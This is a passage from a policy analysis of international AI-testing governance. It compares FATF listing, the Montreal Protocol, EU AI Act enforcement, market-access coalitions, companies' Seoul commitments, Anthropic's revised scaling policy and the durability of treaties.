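The 2023 paper also suggested that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its law before it could get a certificate. Punishment would then be automatic, so a government would need political will to stop it rather than, as is usual, to impose it. But Trager and colleagues acknowledged that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could cause the kind of collapse described above.

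Rating countries from public records is feasible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses public searches to set out tiers from S down to D for countries' rules on AI agents. The top tier requires regulatory action as well as written rules. However, public records mainly show what a government has enacted, and a rating that triggered trade bans would need much better evidence of what the government enforces. Rival blocs could also publish competing ratings, as the report's Beijing origin suggests.

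### How the Financial Action Task Force gets results

Trager's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body. A country that does badly in an FATF review normally gets about a year to fix its worst failings. If it doesn't, the FATF can put it on a "grey list" and agree on a plan of reforms with it. The country comes off the list after a visit confirms it has carried out the reforms. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as Iran and North Korea. For these, the FATF asks governments to require extra checks on transactions, and sometimes to take stronger measures.

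Banks then impose most of the penalties on listed countries. Trager explained that a bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks therefore avoid listed countries altogether.

The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that many non-members adopted the standards because they saw this as in their own interest, so fear of the lists only partly explains their adoption.

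There is good evidence that the system changes laws. Trager and colleagues reported that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can measure money laundering well, so it is much less clear whether the system reduces it. An AI body could similarly count dozens of new testing laws without knowing whether they had prevented any accidents.

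Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's risk group, also recommended the FATF as a model for AI in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Wagman called it "far from perfect" but said it had changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification. Wagman argued that the criteria for AI should assess real-world outcomes, because technical procedures would be obsolete within months. Assessing outcomes would help with the problem of counting laws, but it is hard to do when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

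### Who pays for a bad rating

Listing can do a lot of damage to a poor country. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed. When banks withdraw, migrants may find it harder to send money home and charities may struggle to pay their staff, although neither group helped write the faulty laws.

The FATF partly recognised the problem in 2024, when it decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time to improve. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. All four countries had been on the FATF's grey list, so their governments know the consequences of a bad rating.

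An AI body could easily repeat the mistake. A country with no frontier developer might fail its review because it had no qualified evaluators, and then lose access to chips and models that its hospitals used, even though its failure would pose little danger to anyone else. It would be fairer to rate only countries that host frontier developers or very large data centres, and to ask the rest for little more than incident reports.

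Powerful countries have had much less to fear. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. It has never listed China either. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but had not put Russia on either list by the end of 2025, despite Ukraine's requests.

This is a serious weakness in the precedent, because an AI body would have to influence the United States and China above all. The FATF also gets much of its strength from the dollar, which gives American regulators power over foreign banks. The nearest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips, over which the United States also has much control.

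### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol combined penalties with payments. Its members had to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. A non-member that met the treaty's limits could still trade with members, much as a certified country could under Trager's plan.

Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face a similar difficulty, because customs officers cannot tell whether an untested model helped to design a car. A ban on direct access to a model, or on renting out computing power, would be easier to apply.

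The fund that persuaded China and India to join had a first budget of $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if the two countries took part. After Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped making the main group of chemicals in 2000.

So a club can change a large country's behavior. But the Soviet Union had already joined the treaty, the chemicals were a small part of Russia's economy, and substitutes existed. No substitute would give a government the military and economic advantages it hopes to get from the best AI model. The United States had also supported the treaty from the start. American chemical companies already faced rules at home, and Trager and colleagues noted that the companies probably backed the treaty partly because they wanted foreign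 competitors to face the same rules.

### Which treaties work

Two successful examples are weak evidence, since anyone defending a treaty will choose ones that worked. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to assess the evidence as a whole in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to the project's leader, writing for Democracy Without Borders. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, as Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* reports.

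Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, while those on subjects such as human rights and the environment mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make those other treaties more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so mainly by changing what governments considered normal, and less through slow legal processes.

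Trager and colleagues cited this research as evidence that agreements work best when they include enforcement through trade and finance laws, but that goes further than the findings. A treaty about trade may succeed because exporters in every member country profit from it and lobby to keep it. A testing treaty with trade penalties would still be a safety treaty, and it would impose costs on the most influential companies.

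Enforcement may also look more effective than it is, because governments are more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already expect to keep. Still, the findings give good reason to doubt that declarations without consequences, such as the one from New Delhi, will change much by themselves. They also give some support to repeated meetings and joint testing, which could gradually make it embarrassing for a government to let its developers skip the tests.

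### What Europe can do to a developer

The European Union does not need a treaty to punish a company that sells in Europe. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

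The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If it suspects that a developer has not tested a model properly, it can demand the records. If those are not enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

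These powers are unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea define the models they regulate by a property of the model itself and also set a numerical threshold. But South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to deter a frontier developer.

The Act requires developers to test with methods that reflect the state of the art, but without an agreed standard, a developer can argue for a long time about which methods qualify. The Act also applies only to models on the European market. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype, and the Commission would probably have had little power over a model that its developer had never offered in Europe.

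The Commission's most powerful penalty, withdrawing a model from the market, would also hurt Europeans. Businesses that relied on a leading model would have to switch at short notice while their American competitors continued to use it. A fine avoids this problem, but a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business.

### Making market access depend on tests

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to jointly require pre-release tests and independent audits for access to their markets. According to PYMNTS, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call for an international AI institution by the time LaForge and Orr wrote, though endorsing it is much easier than denying developers access to a market.

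Even one country can sometimes change a developer's behaviour. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. However, a rule that delayed every new model would be a much greater burden on a developer than these small changes were.

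Suppose that a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, a quarter of it in the coalition's countries, and that the tests take one month. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer $1 billion, while delaying it only in the coalition's countries would cost $250 million, so the developer would prefer to release the model elsewhere at once. The coalition would get its tests, but the untested model would already be in use everywhere else, and a criminal abroad could use it to attack a hospital in Brazil or Japan.

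The coalition could close this gap by excluding any developer that released an untested model anywhere. The developer would then lose $250 million a month, so a ban of more than three months would cost it more than the one-time loss of $750 million from delaying release in the rest of the world. But members would have to go without the model during the ban, and they could not stop their citizens from downloading an open-weight model.

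They might also face retaliation. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A government that closed its market to an American model might therefore lose access to American chips as well. Countries with few chips of their own would find it hard to take that risk alone. This is a good argument for LaForge and Orr's coalition, but the risk also makes the coalition harder to assemble.

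### Could anyone move the United States or China?

Trager thinks both countries would probably join his standards body, especially if their trading partners did. In the earlier example, that depends on how much they would lose by staying out. At first sight they would lose a lot, because neither can make the most advanced chips without foreign equipment, materials or factories. The only supplier of something irreplaceable can do far more harm by refusing to sell it than the supplier's share of trade suggests.

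Those suppliers seem unlikely to use this power against the United States, and a threat to do so would not be very believable, because carrying it out would badly harm their own countries. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would have to cut off the country it relies on most for its defence. Dutch lithography machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against their maker, ASML. Washington also controls much of the software for designing chips.

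The suppliers have been reluctant to restrict trade even with China. In June 2026, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chips and AI, while lobbying against the MATCH Act, a US bill that could stop ASML from selling some machines to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The bill would push allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government thinks it goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

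By December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*). The Dutch objected partly to Washington deciding for them, so they might be more willing to enforce a standard they had helped to write. But ASML would still lose the same sales. If even a supporter as committed as the Netherlands, which signed both the September Call and the Paris Declaration, hesitates to give up Chinese customers, Trager's body could not count on others to do so.

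China has a further reason to resist. Other countries already refuse to sell it the most advanced chips and lithography machines, so they cannot threaten to take these away. Like the state in the table that has already lost most of its trade, China could be pressured only by a coalition with a much larger share of the trade that remains. Earlier restrictions also encouraged China to develop its own suppliers. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was supplying a Huawei phone with chips that the controls were supposed to stop it from making. The controls do have an effect, since China remains far behind in total computing capacity, but they have not made it accept anyone's safety rules.

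Relaxing those export controls would be a stronger incentive than tightening them. Only the United States could offer that on a large scale, and its officials have kept export controls out of the AI talks. China could weaken a club by giving outsiders an alternative. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) noted that China's new AI organisation in Shanghai does not include the United States. If that organisation offered its members models and computing power, a country that failed Trager's review would have less to lose.

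Wagman considered an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wanted a broader coalition such as the G20 to keep up the pressure. Starting with the two powers seems more realistic than expecting their trading partners to force them to join. The United States and China might each accept a duty to test if the other did too, but each would need some confidence that the other was not cheating. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* identifies fear of secret cheating as an obstacle to high-stakes agreements.

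American developers may be easier to influence than their government. They want to sell abroad, and if they already had to follow strict rules in Europe, they might ask Washington to apply the same rules to their competitors, as the chemical companies did. Washington can also make a developer comply without foreign help. In June, a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, whereas the White House Accord relies on promises.

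A club would be much more useful once the United States had accepted a testing rule. A developer might then try to avoid the tests by moving its work to a country with looser laws. Most such countries depend on imported chips, so they resemble the ordinary trading state in the example. A coalition that included the United States would control far more than 30% of the trade they need.

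## Do agreements outlast changes of government and technology?

An agreement on testing can fail even if nobody openly breaks it. Members may lose interest or leave, often after an election, or the technology may change so much that the agreed tests no longer measure the danger. The promises that companies and governments made in 2023 and 2024 are now old enough to show both problems.

### The record of the Seoul commitments

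The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to keep at least part of their commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

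By December 2025, 20 companies had joined and 12 of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Some American and European signatories had not published one either. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks.

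Most of the published frameworks contain few commitments that an outsider could hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices, but a company that copied the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and some may do more than they promise.

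Some companies weakened their promises when they revised them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. In the August version, Stelling and colleagues found only a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it is to prove that a company has broken such a promise. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and gave it to AISI only afterwards, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. The lawmakers also objected that Google's safety report was late and lacked detail, and called this "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).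 The commitments ask companies to explain how, if at all, governments take part in testing, but they set no date for giving governments a model, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

Earlier promises have a similar record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI got 83.3%, but the average was 53%. Eleven companies got zero for protecting models from theft. Secrecy may partly explain the zeros, because the scores relied on public information and companies have good reasons not to describe their security.

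The most important promise companies made at Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute said that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, Anthropic itself announced that it had changed its pledge.

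### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of ability and the safeguards each would require, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this version let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so whenever a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

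Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the implied pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the most capable models, such as protection against the best-equipped foreign intelligence services.

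Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

These reasons suit a company that makes money by releasing models. But the measurement problem seems real, since outside reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to promise less.

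Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead but could not make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or if all its close competitors could make such an argument and it could not yet match them. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

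Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack that information. An agreement with common tests and some verification could provide it. So the retreat is evidence against relying on companies' separate promises, but it also gives developers a reason to want a shared standard.

The Seoul commitments did not prevent any of this. They allow a company to change its approach as the science develops, provided that it explains why in public, as Anthropic did.

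### New governments and new names

Governments also changed their positions. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign in Paris three weeks after President Trump took office. Vice-President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation. Britain's new Labour government, which took office in July 2024, also refused to sign, saying the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. China, which had not signed at Seoul, signed in Paris (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

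None of these governments had to withdraw from anything, because a declaration applies only to the day they sign it, and they can decline to sign again at the next summit.

The testing institutes lasted longer, although every name in the table below lost the word "safety".

| Body | Original name | Later names | Change in its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | More emphasis on national security |
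| American institute | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, autumn 2026 | Voluntary standards, security and American competitiveness |
| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Measurement methods, with Britain as coordinator |

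UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* describes changes to the British institute and the Network that were fairly modest, since both continued to test models. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the Network's new name as a move away from institutional safety frameworks and towards comparable measurements. This shift makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay, but makes the Network less likely to agree on which results are too dangerous.

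The latest American name followed a September 2026 order for federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order covers the same technologies as before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

An institute's money and staff are a better guide than its name to whether it will last. At $300,000 per specialist, the American centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing power. AISI, with about eight times as much, could pay for more than 260. The American centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By August, Congress was asking why the centre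 had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which could bring more funding or more political pressure.

A law would give the centre firmer support, because a later president could not abolish it by order, though they could still neglect it. In June 2026, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre by statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress may also take more interest from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies.

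### What continued under a new name

The United States stayed in the Network after its government changed. It missed the joint exercise of July 2025, but hosted the other members in San Diego that December. In February 2026, the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on, and in July 2026 the American and British institutes assessed a Chinese model together.

The Trump administration had its own reasons to stay in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A test of whether an AI model can solve a hacking task doesn't depend on those aims, so the technical staff could continue much of their work while politicians changed the reasons for it.

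This work is the best evidence that cooperation on testing can survive an election, but it took few resources and did not bind any developer. At Seoul, 27 nations promised to set shared risk thresholds, which would require much more from developers. They have not yet agreed on any levels.

Company frameworks survived in another way, by becoming part of the law. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to have them. Under California's law, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. Having a framework is no longer voluntary, but companies still largely decide what goes in it, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

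### How often states leave treaties

States rarely leave treaties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer found in 2005 that they had done so roughly 1,500 times since 1945, or about 25 times a year, across a total of about 5,400 multilateral treaties. In 2019, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 international organisations and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945, or around three a year.

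Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other members had already left. They did not find nationalism to be the main cause, despite the common belief that nationalist governments cause most exits.

These figures make treaties look durable, but they leave out governments that stay in a treaty and ignore it. They may also be a poor guide to the United States today. In January 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, about a third as many exits as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted for all countries over seven decades. The comparison is rough because many of the 66 were UN offices, which their data probably would not include.

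Treaties usually require states to give notice before they leave. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires three months'. By contrast, Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day the company announced it. In a testing agreement, a year's notice would give other members time to negotiate, or to arrange their own tests before untested models from the departing state reached them.

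### How quickly a rule can change

A rule that is hard to abandon is often hard to update too. The table compares how long several kinds of rule take to change.

| Rule | Who has to agree | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's leaders and board | Can take effect the same day | Anthropic issued eight versions in 32 months |
| Institutes' guidance | The institutes that write it | Months | The Network's guidance came seven months after the San Diego meeting |
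| Threshold in an EU law | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member governments object | Usually at least three months after the Commission adopts the change | The AI Act's limit on training compute |
| Limit in a treaty that allows majority votes | Two-thirds of members, with separate majorities of richer and poorer countries | Six months after members receive formal notice | Montreal Protocol limits on listed chemicals |
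| International technical standard | National standards bodies | About three years for a new one | ISO and IEC standards |
| Treaty amendment | Enough states to bring it into force, each by ratifying | Several years | The Doha Amendment on climate |

The Doha Amendment shows how long ratification, the slowest method, can take. In December 2012, governments agreed on new emission limits for 2013 to 2020. Not enough of them ratified the amendment until late 2020, and it came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A capability threshold for frontier AI would be useless if it took eight years to come into force.

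Rules that a company can change quickly are also easy to abandon. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent to add, in 2024, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, to split it in two in 2025 and to merge it again in 2026. It also needed no one's consent to drop its pledge to pause.

### Designs that help a rule keep up

Negotiators can avoid much of this problem by making the duty to test hard to change but the details easy to update. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not, and separately lists the chemicals that need the closest monitoring. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. Members agreed in November 2019 to add this family of chemicals, and the change took effect the following June without any state needing to ratify it. Twenty-seven months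 from the attack to the updated lists is quick for a treaty with more than 190 members, but AI developers would have released several generations of models in that time.

Scheduled reviews can make changes to an agreement routine. Members of the Montreal Protocol must reassess its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels, and they have tightened the limits several times. A testing agreement would need reviews much more often, perhaps every six months. It would also need a rule for what happens if members cannot agree on a new test. A government that disliked testing could get its way by stalling if the old test lapsed, but it would gain less from delay if the old test stayed in force until members replaced it.

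A threshold based on computing can also become outdated as training gets more efficient. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability. After three years, they could build an equally dangerous model with about 4 × 10^23 operations, and the treaty would not cover it. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as taking control of a company network without human help, would still apply.

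But thresholds based on ability bring back the problem Anthropic had with unclear test results. An agreement can deal with this by requiring developers to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever testers cannot rule it out. Anthropic took this approach. Companies would dislike the rule because it would sometimes delay harmless models, but it would give them a reason to develop better tests.

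Anthropic has since replaced its lists of required safeguards for future models with a demand for "strong arguments" that the risk is low. This wording will not go out of date, but Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, so the approach needs an outside judge.

Majority voting also risks binding a state to a rule it would never have accepted. The International Whaling Commission lets members opt out of a new rule by formally objecting to it. Norway objected when the commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, and it still hunts whales legally. Japan eventually accepted the ban but left the commission in 2019. If an AI agreement let a majority tighten thresholds, the United States could similarly opt out or withdraw. Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting what a majority may change. For example, a majority might be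 able to update test tasks and methods, while a stricter threshold would need the consent of the states that host frontier developers.

### Fast clubs and costly exits

How quickly an agreement can be revised seems to depend at least as much on its voting rule as on its number of members. Supporters of small groups argue that such groups can revise their rules faster, and the Network's guidance gives this argument some support. But the Montreal Protocol includes every UN member, and its parties can still tighten a limit within months of a vote, while a small group that needs unanimity can be stuck for years. The Financial Action Task Force can also change its standards without waiting for ratification.

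Like-minded groups should lose fewer members at first, if von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are right that states leave when their preferences diverge. But an election can quickly change a government's preferences. Britain and the United States were founding members of the same testing group, yet for part of 2026 one blocked the other's early access to models. If a testing agreement began in 2027, the United States would hold a presidential election the following year.

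Supporters of open forums argue that a government loses more by leaving a large agreement, because it offends more countries and gives up its say in more decisions. The United States still withdrew from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, although nearly every country belongs to both. Wide membership probably does more to keep smaller countries from leaving, since they have less power to get what they want in other ways.

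Wide membership does help an agreement survive a member's exit. When the United States first left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, no other country followed, and it rejoined within four months under a new president. A testing agreement would be more fragile. If the United States left, the remaining members could keep the methods, the trained staff and the incident reports, but they would lose guaranteed early access to most of the models they wanted to test, whether the group had ten members or 193.

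Open forums also make it easier for states to return. China and the United States each did not sign one summit text but signed the next. Neither had to apply for readmission or persuade the others that it had changed. A club that rewards its members with chips or early access to models would have to be stricter about readmission. Otherwise, a government could leave whenever a test was inconvenient and come back for the benefits.
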